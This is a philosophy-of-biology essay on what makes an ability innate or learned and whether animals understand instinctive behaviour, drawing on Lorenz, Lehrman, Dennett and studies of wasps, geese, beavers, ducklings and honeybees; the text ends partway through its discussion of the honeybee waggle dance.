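# Innate and learned understanding

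## What do "innate", "learned" and "understanding" mean, and can the first two be told apart?

Biologists and psychologists call an ability innate if an animal has it without learning, and learned if it comes from experience. The philosopher Mark Cain points out in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* that spiders do not learn how to spin webs, and trout do not learn where to lay their eggs. A child who has often stacked wooden blocks, by contrast, has learned to see before she lets go that the next block will bring the tower down, and can explain why. Plato and Aristotle disagreed about which abilities are innate, as did philosophers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and since Darwin people have tried to settle the question by experiment. Nativists hold that much of what we know is part of our initial state or develops from it without outside help, while empiricists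 attribute most of it to experience.

The spider and the child differ in where their abilities came from. They also seem to differ in what they understand, which is a separate question.

### Understanding and competence

To understand something is to grasp it well enough to predict it, handle changed cases, notice errors and, in the fullest form, explain it. The child with the blocks can do all of this. She expects the tower to fall if the top block sticks out too far. Given a long plank instead of cubes, she shifts it until it balances. If she sees a tower that stays up when it should fall, she suspects that the blocks are glued. Asked why her own tower fell, she says that too much of it was hanging over the edge. Psychologists would credit her with a mental model, an internal structure that represents how some part of the world works and that she can use to work out what would happen. The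 model need not resemble textbook physics, and a person can have some of the four abilities without the others. Many people can pack a car boot well but cannot explain how they do it. So understanding comes in degrees, and explanation is probably the ability most often missing.

Competence requires less than understanding, because it is only reliably doing the right thing, whether or not one grasps why it is right. Darwin made this lack of understanding part of his account of instinct in *The Origin of Species*, which Browne quotes in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*. He describes an instinctive action as one that we would need experience to perform, that an animal performs without any, and that many individuals perform in the same way "without their knowing for what purpose it is performed". This may well be true of spiders, but making it part of the definition rules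 out by wording alone that an unlearned ability could ever come with understanding. Competence without understanding can also be learned. A pupil can learn to divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying, and get every answer right without knowing why the method works.

Phylogeny is the evolutionary history of a species, and ontogeny is the development of one individual from fertilised egg onwards. Every trait has both an evolutionary and a developmental history. A spider's ability to spin a web evolved over millions of generations, but it also depends on the growth of that particular spider's body and nervous system. Much of the disagreement over the word "innate" comes from people answering a question about one of these histories with facts about the other.

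### Candidate definitions, and one bird to try them on

Most philosophers who have looked into the question reject the common idea that innate means genetic. *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) credits the reason to Elliott Sober. If a woman is six feet tall, it makes no sense to ask how many of the inches came from her genes and how many from her food, because without either she would have no height at all. Geneticists can instead ask how far differences in height across a population go along with differences in genes. But the answer depends on the population and the range of conditions they compare, and the method gives no answer for a trait that never varies, such as having one head.

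The brown-headed cowbird, a North American songbird that leaves its eggs in other birds' nests, is a good test of the distinction between innate and learned. A male that has never heard another cowbird sing still produces a fair approximation of his species' song. But experience also influences his song, which develops partly in response to how females react when he courts them.

A trait can be absent at birth and still be called innate, as beards are, so the cowbird's song could be innate even though nestlings do not sing. In *Conceived This Way* (2018), Gualtiero Piccinini and Robert Northcott defend a more careful version of the idea that innate traits are those present at birth. For them, a trait is innate to the degree that it was caused by factors inside the organism at the organism's origin, which allows for traits that appear late. The cowbird's song would be innate to the extent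 that it was caused by what was in the egg rather than by the females. The proposal depends on their method of measuring degrees of causation, which has to answer Sober's point about the inches.

Richard Samuels, a philosopher of cognitive science, considers a trait innate if no psychological process, such as conditioning, perception or inference, explains how the organism acquired it, so that the explanation falls to biology or some other science. This fits the cowbird rather well. The isolated male had no song to learn from, so the general form of his song is innate, while the adjustments he makes in response to females look like ordinary learning. But Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, reportedly acquired new personality traits after an iron rod went through the front of his brain. No psychological process gave him those traits, and nobody would call them innate. Samuels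 therefore adds that the trait must be one that would develop under normal conditions for the species. Muhammad Ali Khalidi offers adolescent depression as a counterexample. It is fairly common in normal teenage life and may have a purely chemical explanation, but few people would call it innate.

André Ariew proposes that a trait, bodily or mental, is innate to the degree that its development is buffered against variation in the environment. Biologists call this buffering canalization, after C. H. Waddington's picture of a ball rolling down a grooved slope. The deeper the groove, the harder it is to shake the ball out of it. Ariew's proposal explains why a universal trait need not be innate. Everyone believes that water quenches thirst and everyone carries gut bacteria, but we acquire both from our environment. The proposal also ranks birdsong by how innate it is. Song is most innate in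 a bird that sings correctly after growing up in silence, less so in one that needs to hear some song of any kind, and least in one that needs a tutor of its own species.

Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery argued in 2008 that no single scale measures how independent a trait is of the environment. A song sparrow's song depends heavily on what the young bird hears from other males. The cowbird's song depends on this less, so by that measure it is more innate. But courtship with females affects the cowbird's song more than it affects the songs of most sparrows, so by this second measure the cowbird's song is less innate. A trait at the innate end of one scale may therefore be anywhere on another. Elizabeth O'Neill recommends always stating which environmental factor one has in mind. That is sensible, though it raises the question of what the word "innate" adds once the factor is named.

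Finally, defining innate traits as those that natural selection produced seems both too broad and too narrow. The definition covers the cowbird's song, which selection presumably shaped. But selection also gave other songbirds the capacity to learn their songs from adults, and a learned song can be as well adapted as an unlearned one. The defensive armour of the water flea *Daphnia pulex* is clearly an adaptation, but a flea grows it only if it detects chemical traces of predators while it is developing. The definition also excludes hereditary diseases, which are not adaptations, even though nobody learns them.

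### Griffiths's charge

Griffiths had gone further in 2002, arguing that "innate" has no single meaning. He thought the word combines several ideas, and that people who use it slide from one to another without noticing. He and his colleagues later separated three: fixity (the environment makes no difference to how the trait develops), typicality (the whole species, or all of one sex, has it) and function (it serves some purpose). They wrote short descriptions of birdsong that varied these features independently and asked people without scientific training whether the song was innate. Evidence of either fixity or typicality alone was enough for people to call the song innate. Function pushed judgments the same way, but less. When Joshua Knobe and Samuels gave the questionnaire to scientists in 2013, they answered much as the untrained people had. The samples were small and the questions concerned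 only birdsong, so these studies are limited evidence of how people use the word.

The slide matters because each idea needs its own evidence. In 1919 the psychologist Knight Dunlap complained of a writer who posited an instinct of pugnacity and inferred that war would always be with us. Even if every human group were quarrelsome, that would show only that the trait is typical, not whether a different upbringing could change it. Patrick Bateson, who studied how young birds become attached to a parent, made the same complaint about traits present at birth. His work showed that traits that appear very early can be highly sensitive to particular features of the surroundings. He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli counted twenty-six candidate definitions of innateness in the literature. Eight survived their criticism, and they saw no reason to assume without evidence that a trait meeting one of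 the eight also meets the others.

Griffiths would drop the word "innate" from science. Fiona Cowie is more tolerant of it, arguing that vague concepts can be fruitful and citing the work on language that followed Noam Chomsky. In *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, Ritchie develops a reply from within cognitive science. Biology may well use "innate" in many senses, but students of the mind can still use it in one sense, that a capacity is not learned, provided they do so consistently. This is clearly the relevant sense for asking whether unlearned abilities can amount to understanding. We still need to say what learning is and show that its absence can ever be established. The best-known dispute about instinct was over the second problem.

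### Lorenz and Lehrman

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, the study of behaviour as a product of evolution, in the years around the Second World War. They studied a species' characteristic movements much as an anatomist studies its bones. Lorenz's favourite example was the way a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of the nest. She reaches over it, hooks it with her bill and draws it back, and every goose does this in essentially the same way every time. For the early ethologists, innate behaviour was constant in form, typical of the species, and fully formed when it appeared, even in animals that had grown up alone and never practised it.

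Ethologists tested for innateness with the deprivation experiment, in which they raised an animal without any opportunity to learn a behaviour and then gave it an occasion to perform it. For example, they would raise a songbird from egg to adult without letting it hear its own species. If it sang the species' song the following spring, they called the song innate.

Daniel Lehrman, a young American psychologist, attacked this in 1953 in "A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior". The dispute became so heated that a French foundation brought leading figures in the field together in Paris the next year. Gregory Kohn reviews the background to that meeting in *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954* (2024). Lehrman accepted that naive animals perform these behaviours but denied that this made the behaviours innate. He argued that nothing resembling egg-rolling exists ready-made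 in the fertilised egg or in the genes. At each stage of growth, the animal's existing structures and activities interact with its surroundings to produce new ones. An animal raised in isolation has still had warmth, food, gravity, its own movements and the sensations they cause, so the experimenter can conclude only that the particular thing withheld was not needed. The animal may still have needed some other experience.

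Lehrman's example was the pecking of newly hatched chicks. The Chinese psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had traced it to the egg, where the embryo's heartbeat makes its head bob. On this account, pecking develops from a movement that the chick has been making for days.

Tinbergen changed his mind, and in 1963 he wrote that one can state the result of a deprivation experiment correctly only in negative terms, by naming the feature of the environment that turned out not to matter. Lorenz conceded less, but in his 1965 book he accepted that no behaviour, taken whole, is innate. He now held instead that some of the information that makes the behaviour fit the world can be innate.

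Calluses illustrate what Lorenz meant. A woman who works with her hands has calluses on her palms but not on the backs of her hands, because her palms are what get rubbed. Ostriches hatch with calluses already in the places that will later press on the ground, before anything has rubbed them. In Lorenz's view, the fit between callus and pressure point can have only two sources. Either the individual took in information about its surroundings during its life (the ontogenetic source), which in the case of behaviour means learning, or natural selection built the information into the lineage over many generations (the phylogenetic source). Kuo's account of pecking leaves out what struck Lorenz most, which is that pecking gets the chick fed. If pecking is merely an after-effect of a heartbeat, its usefulness for feeding is a coincidence.

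A stickleback population on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State illustrates the phylogenetic source. Male sticklebacks usually have red bellies, which females find attractive. In one stream system the males turned black about 8,000 years ago, probably under pressure from predators, and the females there have mated with black males ever since. The biologist Ernst Mayr reported that, given a choice, these females picked a red male over a black one five times out of six. They cannot have learned the preference from the males around them. The only obvious explanation is that they inherited it from ancestors for whom red marked a suitable mate.

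Lorenz also answered the complaint that no animal lives without experience. He meant that experimenters should withhold only experience from which the animal could have got the specific information the behaviour requires. Withholding all experience would be impossible and pointless. A young bird, for example, can be given warmth and food, because it could not learn its song from them.

This is a good reply to the version of Lehrman's argument that rests on warmth and food. Its weak point is the word "relevant".

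The experimenter has to guess in advance which experiences could matter, but animals have turned out to depend on some that nobody would have guessed. For instance, how much a mother rat licks her male pups affects their sexual performance as adults.

### Experience before birth

The American psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found an instructive case in mallard ducklings. A mallard mother leads her brood from the nest with a special call, and newly hatched ducklings strongly prefer it to the calls of other species. Even ducklings from eggs incubated in isolation prefer it, so by the ethologists' test the preference is innate. Gottlieb noticed, however, that ducklings make sounds before they hatch. In a 1968 study, listed in the review *Development of the capacity to suffer in embryos and chicks*, he and his colleagues found that almost all duck embryos could produce multiple notes by day 24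 of incubation. A duckling incubated in isolation can therefore still hear its own calls before it hatches.

*Developmental and dynamic systems* reports that he next prevented embryos from vocalising, and that after hatching they did not prefer the mallard call. When he played a chicken's call to silenced embryos in isolation, they hatched preferring that call.

So the preference depends on hearing something in the egg, and what the embryo hears can redirect it. Lorenz could still have objected that a duckling's peeping is not its mother's call, yet a duckling that hears only peeping ends up preferring a call it has never heard. Unless the two sounds share whatever feature matters, hearing the peeping does not give the duckling the information it needs to pick out its mother's call. This objection does not apply to the silenced ducklings that came to prefer the chicken call, because they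 had heard that exact call. The effects of hearing sounds in the egg are not limited to ducks. According to *Exposure to calls before hatching affects the post-hatching behaviour of domestic chickens*, some sounds that birds hear in the egg alter their later responses to other types of call, which makes simple association an unlikely explanation.

The experience that shapes the early visual system, if it can be called experience, comes from inside the animal. Before a young mammal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina about once a minute. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* lists chicks, turtles, cats and rats among the animals that have these waves. The signals travel to a relay station in the brain that has separate layers for the left and right eyes. Chemical cues first sort the incoming fibres roughly by eye, and the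 waves then refine the sorting, because connections between cells that fire together grow stronger. The refinement fails if experimenters disrupt the waves with drugs or genetic changes. Feller (2009), in *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections*, argues that the pattern of the waves guides the wiring, so the waves do more than permit the refinement.

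Retinal waves are patterned signals that change the brain by the same kind of rule that operates when an animal learns from what it sees. *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* therefore proposes the label "innate learning". But Ritchie argues that a process counts as learning only if it takes in inputs caused by the environment and generalises from them by some rule. The process driven by retinal waves uses such a rule, but the waves originate inside the animal, so on his view the wiring they produce is unlearned.

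Tadpoles make it harder to separate innate from learned. *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* explains that they develop in open water, where light from their surroundings activates the retinal cells and guides visual development as retinal waves do in mammals. By Ritchie's test, the tadpole learns what the kitten does not, though much the same kind of process is at work in both. I think the test still draws the line in the right place, for Lorenz's reason. The light carries information about the tadpole's pond, but a wave in a kitten's closed eye carries none about its surroundings, so if the resulting wiring suits the world the kitten will see, the fit has to come from its ancestry.

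### The objection in its 2024 form

Lehrman's argument also came up later in a debate about human infants. Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, holds that infants have several early, automatic systems of "core knowledge" that represent things such as objects, places and number, and that these systems are innate. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, praise her evidence but object that her theory does not explain how the systems develop.

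Moore and Lewkowicz argue that learning is only one kind of experience, so showing that a newborn did not learn something does not show that experience played no part. In their view, individuals inherit genes and other resources, not finished abilities, and each generation builds its abilities afresh. Natural selection changes the make-up of populations but cannot build an individual's abilities. They also hold that deprivation experiments on fish are open to the objection Lehrman raised in 1953. Moore and Lewkowicz worry that once researchers have called an ability "core", they will stop asking where it came from. Knowing how such abilities arise could matter, they argue, for conditions like autism, in which some of them develop differently.

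In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) tightens her definitions. A cognitive system is innate if it is present and working when the infant first has an informative encounter with the things it applies to. It is learned if such encounters shaped it. Moore and Lewkowicz define learning as functional change resulting from experience. Spelke replies that a concussion from a fall can change how someone thinks, but that this change is not learning. She also rejects their demand that researchers treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until they have ruled it out. No experiment could meet that standard, because no animal lives without the stimulation of a heartbeat. She suspects that experience does shape the brain before birth, and that the most important experiences are ones the brain generates itself.

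The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Moore and Lewkowicz are right that "innate" does not explain how anything develops, but Spelke's definition does not require it to. A duckling that prefers the mallard call the first time it hears one has an innate preference in her sense, even though it had to hear its own voice to develop that preference. This holds only if hearing its own peeping does not count as an encounter with mallard calls.

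Nativists also reply that learning requires some capacity to learn. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence, whom Ritchie quotes, observe that people learn things about the world and rocks do not, and that even empiricists usually take whatever explains this difference to be innate. The classical empiricists allowed inborn senses and an inborn capacity for association. So the live disagreement is about what kind of learning mechanisms we start with. Empiricists expect a few general ones that work on any subject, while nativists expect many specialised ones, such as for language or for understanding other minds.

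An experiment on language illustrates one argument for a specialised learning mechanism. In "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one", the word "one" stands for "red ball", which is evidence about how the phrase is built. Jeffrey Lidz and colleagues searched records of adults talking to children and found that only 0.02 per cent of sentences using "one" in this way were informative on this point. Yet eighteen-month-olds who heard "Look! A yellow bottle" and then a question about "another one" looked longer at a picture of a second yellow bottle. The researchers concluded that the children could not have learned this through general learning from so little evidence. Empiricists can dispute that conclusion, but both sides accept that children learn their language and disagree only about the kind of learning involved.

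### The working sense of "innate"

From here on, an ability is innate if the individual has it without having learned it, and learned if the individual acquired it from experience through a process that responds to the information in that experience. Changes caused by concussions, food or warmth therefore don't count as learned. Spiders' web-building is innate in this sense, and so is the wiring that retinal waves refine. The cowbird's song is innate in that males don't need to hear other males to develop it, but they partly learn it from females. The silenced ducklings learned to prefer the chicken's call. The ordinary duckling's preference for its mother's call is a borderline case, and it is better to leave it unclassified than to stretch a definition to fit it.

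Calling an ability innate implies nothing else about it. The ability may appear late, vary within the species, change with experience after it appears, or have no function, and each of these possibilities needs its own evidence. A deprivation experiment is evidence only that the ability was not learned from the experiences the experimenter withheld.

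## Do animals understand what they do by instinct?

A spider that spins a good web without having learned how may or may not understand what webs are for. Darwin made ignorance of purpose part of his description of instinct, but researchers can also test for it. The usual test is to interfere so that the behaviour no longer achieves anything, then see whether the animal carries on. Ethologists and philosophers have relied heavily on three such cases, involving a wasp, a goose and the beaver.

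### The wasp and the cricket

Female digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* store food for offspring they will never meet. The wasp digs a burrow, finds a cricket and stings it, which paralyses it without killing it. She drags it to the burrow and leaves it on the threshold while she briefly goes inside, apparently to check that all is well. Then she comes out, pulls the cricket in, lays her eggs beside it, closes the burrow and flies off. When the grubs hatch, they eat the cricket, which is still fresh.

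If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside her burrow, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in alone again. In the version cognitive scientists usually tell, this continues as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket, and one wasp did it forty times. That version comes from a 1963 book by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, who compared the routine to subroutines stored in a computer. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks clever. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the wasp in his books for thirty years, partly to ask whether humans might be sphexish in less obvious ways.

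Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, went back to the original reports and found that the wasps' behavior varied more than the story suggests. The forty repetitions come from the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who described them in 1879. Every wasp he tested in that colony kept repeating the routine. In another colony, the wasps learned after two or three rounds to take the cricket by its antennae and drag it straight in. Wasps at a third place repeated the routine every time. Fabre decided, without saying why, that the wasps that kept repeating it were the normal ones. This fit his views, since he rejected evolution and believed that God had fixed each species' instincts.

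George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists and Darwinians, repeated the test on a related species that hunts grasshoppers. Their wasp gave up the inspection after four rounds on one day, four on the next and seven on the last. Wooldridge left this result out, although he seems to have taken the story from a popular biology book of 1931 that reports it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

Later results fell in between. In the 1930s and 1940s G. P. Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, got a species of wasp that hunts caterpillars to repeat the routine up to twenty times. In 1959 Walter Teschner got only three or four repetitions from a close relative. Jane Brockmann's test of 31 wasps, published in 1985, was the most careful. While each wasp was in her burrow, Brockmann moved the prey to one of fifteen places up to eight centimetres from the entrance, using all fifteen in random order.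 Twelve wasps went back inside every time. Ten stopped doing so and pulled the prey in from where Brockmann had put it. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four failed to finish for other reasons.

The repeated visit also has uses. Some of Teschner's wasps turned round inside the burrow to come out head first and grab the prey, so they could not skip going in. Brockmann thought that prey dragged in carelessly would easily jam in the tunnel, which makes it worth putting the prey back in the right spot each time.

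Keijzer's history refutes the claim that a digger wasp is an automaton that cannot leave its loop, but it is weaker evidence about what wasps understand. A wasp that stops inspecting her burrow after four rounds may have noticed that the inspection is pointless, or her tendency to go inside may just have weakened with repetition, as many responses do. Teschner's wasp number 91 is a better candidate for insight. Her burrow was on a steep sandy slope, and six times her caterpillar slid away before she could turn and grab it. The seventh time, she held it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned. That was a new solution to a real problem, but one wasp that succeeded once after six failures could also have found it by varying her movements.

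Baerends found more impressive behavior in his wasps than the cricket test shows. Each wasp maintained several nests at once and visited each nest without prey before stocking it. By swapping the contents of artificial plaster nests, he showed that what a wasp found on this visit determined how many caterpillars she brought, even the following day. She remembers the state of each nest and acts on it. Nobody has devised a test of whether she has any idea that the larva she is feeding will become a wasp.

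Keijzer suggests that the simpler story survived because people see an animal as less of an agent when someone else controls it completely, and the forty repetitions make the wasp look like a puppet. The story also suits both sides of an old argument, since Fabre could use it to set insects apart from thinking humans and Wooldridge could use it to argue that humans are mechanisms too.

### The goose and the missing egg

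A greylag goose takes some care when she rolls an egg back to her nest. According to a description reproduced on the textbook page *Konrad Lorenz*, she stretches her neck out fully and approaches the egg with a low waddle that she uses at no other time. When the underside of her bill touches the egg, she slowly draws her neck in and rolls it back, moving her bill from side to side to keep the egg on course. If the egg escapes, she returns to the nest, sees it still lying outside and starts again.

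When a greylag goose had begun to reach for an egg outside her nest, Lorenz and Tinbergen took the egg away. She still went through the whole retrieval movement, drawing nothing back to the nest. In their report, *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), they distinguished two components of the behaviour. The taxis is the sideways steering, which depends on feeling the egg and mostly disappears when the egg is gone. The instinctive pattern is the pull towards the nest, which runs to its end once it has started.

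The usual conclusion is that the goose does not pull in order to get the egg back, since she would then stop when there was no egg. This is more persuasive because she moves slowly. A person swatting at a fly cannot cancel the swing when the fly leaves, but the goose has time to notice that the egg is gone. On the other hand, she does check the result between attempts, when she looks out from the nest and goes back for an egg that got away. Browne counts this sort of persistence among the marks of purposive action, although he denies that instinctive behaviour generally has them. The simpler explanation is that any egg outside the nest sets off the routine, including one that has just escaped.

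There is also disagreement about whether the pull is a fixed programme. A web demonstration called *Fixed Action Pattern* simulates the goose as a feedback system, which keeps adjusting its output to hold some perceived quantity at a target value. If that quantity suddenly vanishes, as the egg does, the system keeps moving in much the same way. So the goose's continued pull after the egg is removed doesn't show whether she is running through a stored sequence or correcting as she goes. Even if she is correcting, that would not show that she understands the purpose of what she is doing, since a thermostat also works by feedback.

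### Beavers and the sound of water

A beaver dam raises the water level, and the deeper water protects the animals and lets them swim to their food. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson studied young beavers in captivity and published a long account of them in 1971. According to Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build*, the beavers built nearly perfect dams on their first attempt when he released them into running water. In still or silent water, they burrowed instead.

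Wilsson then played them recordings of running water. The beavers piled mud and sticks over the loudspeakers, even when these were on a dry floor or inside a concrete wall. In the most informative version, described in Gizmodo's *How to Manipulate a Beaver*, he let water escape silently through a clear pipe, where the beavers could see it, and played the sound somewhere else. They covered the loudspeaker but did not manage to plug the pipe.

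If beavers understood that dams hold water back, we would expect them to try to block the leak. Instead they seem to follow a rule like "put material where the noise is", which works well on a stream, where the noise comes from the leak. Bennett (1993) argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that if one rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers all of a creature's behaviour, we have no grounds for crediting it with thoughts about its goal. But a clear pipe is a strange object for a beaver, so the animals may have failed to recognise the leak.

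Wild beavers do not seem to simply build dams wherever they hear running water. Wirgiliusz Żurowski tracked beavers that had returned to two Polish lake districts, checking every site at least twice a year from 1974 to 1990, and reported 27 dams at 17 sites in *Building activity of beavers* (1992). Only one of those sites had running water he could hear where there had been no dam before. On the Krutynia river he found many noisy places but never saw beavers build a dam at any of them. The river was more than a metre deep and its banks had plenty of winter food, so a dam there would have gained the beavers little.

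At one brook, two groups of beavers used up the winter food around their ponds. Each then built another dam a few dozen metres downstream, and the new pools gave them access to fresh trees. Żurowski concluded that beavers build mainly for safety, and that the sound of water may matter mostly as a sign that an existing dam is leaking. That would make beavers' response to the loudspeakers seem more sensible. But beavers may hear a trickle that a person cannot, and the new dams would have given them access to food whether or not they built them for that purpose.

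Other evidence counts against a single trigger. In *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow by a Beaver*, Hartman (1975) separated the flow of water from its sound and found that his one young beaver avoided the sound. A Harvard researcher named Kennedy, quoted in the blog post *Beavers go to Harvard*, remarks that if hearing water were enough, beavers would be trying to dam Niagara. Cabinet magazine describes how Lewis Henry Morgan, in the nineteenth century, recorded dams that beavers had fitted to awkward sites, including a levee that incorporated a fallen tree. He took these as evidence that beavers adjust their designs.

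According to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Animal Minds*, the zoologist Donald Griffin wrote that beavers cut pieces of wood to fit particular holes, and he thought such versatile behaviour suggested conscious thought. A rule about noise does not easily explain cutting wood to fit. The beaver has to respond to the shape of the gap, though it need not know what a dam is for.

### Competence without comprehension

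In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) imagines a child who watches a weaverbird make its hanging nest and then copies it, using the same grasses in the same order. The two would look the same on film, but he thinks it would be a big mistake to credit the bird with the child's thoughts. The bird has a set of special-purpose routines that evolution has assembled on the "need to know" principle of a spy agency, which gives each agent only the information required for its own task. In a commando team, by contrast, each member knows as much of the plan as possible, so that the team can improvise when something goes wrong.

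The need-to-know design works as long as the world stays the way it was when the routines evolved. Researchers can therefore find out which design an animal has by presenting it with unusual obstacles and opportunities. Dennett's favourite example of such a test is Wilsson's experiment with loudspeakers.

Dennett calls this competence without comprehension, and he developed the idea most fully in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. A behaviour can have a good reason that nobody has ever thought of. For example, it is useful for a digger wasp to put her prey back in the right place before she drags it in, because badly placed prey jams. Wasps that did so presumably left more offspring than wasps that did not, which is enough to explain why wasps do it now. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales, and Brockmann may have been the first to think of this one. Her discovery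 that the visits are useful shows that repeating them is not stupid, but Dennett can accept this and still deny that the wasp understands why the repetition is useful.

Browne comes to a similar conclusion about the Olympic Peninsula sticklebacks that still prefer red males. An ethologist can infer from the females' preference that their ancestors mated with red males, much as a climatologist can infer past weather from tree rings. This does not mean the females know anything about their ancestors, any more than the tree knows about past weather.

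Dennett turns this into a rule that we should not attribute comprehension to an animal whose competence we can explain without it. Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, compares the rule to the canon of Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British psychologist of the late nineteenth century, who held that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. She also points out that few if any individual actions could come only from sophisticated thinking, so a rule that favours the simpler explanation will exclude such thinking in nearly every case. Justifying the rule therefore requires assumptions about what kinds of mind exist and how they evolved. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) replies by describing the absence of human-level comprehension as a null hypothesis. That seems a fair starting point for an investigation, as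 long as nobody treats it as a finding.

Griffin argued that we should not assume an animal acting on instinct has nothing going on in its mind. Humans also do many things automatically and without learning them, such as coughing and vomiting, yet we are aware of doing them and can even think while we cough. Gould (2004), in an obituary of Griffin, calls the argument deadly effective. It counters the inference from "innate" to "mindless", but it gives less support to the claim that animals understand what they do by instinct, because being aware of coughing is not the same as knowing that coughs clear the airway. People learn that, and babies cough well without knowing it.

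### Four kinds of creature

Dennett's larger scheme ranks creatures by how they find good things to do. He stresses that it is a cartoon of real minds.

Darwinian creatures are born with their behaviour fixed. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes produce variants, the worse ones die out, and no individual gets better at anything during its life. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, can try out different actions and repeat those that bring a reward. This depends on innate reinforcers that happen to favour useful behaviour, since an animal that found poison rewarding would soon die.

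Trial and error is risky because an early error may be fatal. Popperian creatures avoid some of this risk by trying actions out in their heads. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The animal needs an inner stand-in for the world with enough information to reject actions that would go badly. The stand-in need not be a replica. In Dennett's example, an inner stove does not have to burn an inner finger. Dennett thinks humans are probably not the only Popperian creatures.

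Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also equip their minds with tools that others have designed. Gregory noted that a pair of scissors is a result of intelligence and also makes its owner more capable. Words are the most important of these tools, because they let a person use what other people have found out. In Dennett's view, only humans are fully Gregorian and only they have comprehension in the full sense, though he considers even human comprehension partial and variable.

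Dennett places the rat between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures. A rat that falls ill once after eating something with a distinctive flavour will avoid that food from then on. Psychologists call this the Garcia effect, after John Garcia. A purely Skinnerian animal would need several bouts of illness to learn as much. Like a Popperian creature, the rat seems to have an updated picture of which foods are dangerous. But it relies so completely on the link between flavour and sickness that an experimenter can easily fool it, for instance by giving it a harmless food and then making it ill some other way. Dennett considers this a crude substitute for a model that the animal comprehends. The effect also shows how closely the innate and the learned can be joined, because the rat learns which food to avoid through an innate readiness to link illness with food.

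The scheme sorts abilities more neatly than species. A digger wasp's inspection looks Darwinian, but a wasp that stops inspecting after four rounds has changed her behaviour in response to events, as a Skinnerian creature would.

### De Waal's objection, and the gaps between the kinds

The primatologist Frans de Waal wrote in 1991 that if chimpanzees behave socially as we do, the simplest supposition is that "the underlying psychological processes must be similar too". Humans and chimpanzees separated only about six million years ago, so it would be odd if evolution had produced the same behaviour in each by different means. Dennett agrees that this is the simplest assumption, and an attractive one, but he advises setting it aside because nature is full of competence without comprehension, which makes similar behaviour poor evidence of similar thought.

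De Waal's argument depends on close kinship, so it is strongest for apes and very weak for wasps. It doesn't support crediting the wasp *Sphex* with foresight because she provisions her young as a careful parent would. For chimpanzees the dispute is harder to settle, since simplicity can count for either side. Clatterbuck observes that it is simpler to assume that close relatives think alike, but that it may also be simpler to explain language, complex tools and our other distinctive traits by one large change in the human line than by many separate ones.

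She then asks how one of Dennett's creatures could have evolved into the next. The step from Darwinian to Skinnerian is fairly clear in outline. Neurons compete to form lasting connections, reward preserves some of them, and animals whose rewards favour useful behaviour leave more descendants. The step from Skinnerian to Popperian is unclear. A Skinnerian animal's actions succeed or fail in the world, but a Popperian animal uses a model to test actions without performing them, and Dennett says it need not comprehend the model. Clatterbuck asks what, in that case, selects among the outcomes the model produces.

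Dennett conceded that he had neglected this and sketched an answer. Imagined actions arouse feelings, so some options have a bad "smell" before the animal tries them. Natural selection could have built up such reactions gradually, with the rat's aversion near one end of a continuum. This explains how the animal can choose without an inner judge. It also makes the simplest Popperian creature less thoughtful than the name suggests, since it goes by feeling where a person might weigh the consequences.

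Clatterbuck has a similar worry about the move to language. Words help people notice relations between things, but people must already be able to pick out a relation to learn a word for it. If that takes comprehension, then comprehension came before words, and Dennett would have to accept that some animals without language have it. Dennett replies that children use words long before they fully grasp them, and that comprehension grows out of using them. He suggests that imitation, cooperation and language could have developed together, each in a primitive form at first, but this does not explain why the same thing did not happen in other species that imitate one another.

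Part of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. In ordinary speech, we would say that a Popperian creature understands a good deal even though it cannot explain it. Dennett reserves "comprehension" for something closer to having reasons and being able to consider them.

### Instincts that bend

The wasp, the goose and the beaver became famous because their behaviour looked rigid. Honeybees and New Caledonian crows have innate abilities in which experience can play a larger part.

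A honeybee that has found food performs a waggle dance on the comb. She runs forward while shaking her body, circles back and runs again. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the food relative to the sun, and its duration indicates the distance. The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses the dance as an example of a representation because it can be wrong. All honeybee species dance, and biologists long regarded the dance as a textbook example of instinct.

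In *Social signal learning of the waggle dance in honey bees* (2023), Shihao Dong and colleagues set up colonies of young bees of the same age, so there were no experienced foragers to follow. When these bees began to forage, they danced without ever having followed a dance, which shows that the basic pattern does not have to be learned. But their dances were more disordered than those of bees that had followed experienced dancers, their angles varied more from run to run, and they signalled the distance wrongly. The angles improved with practice, but the error in distance lasted for the rest of their lives.

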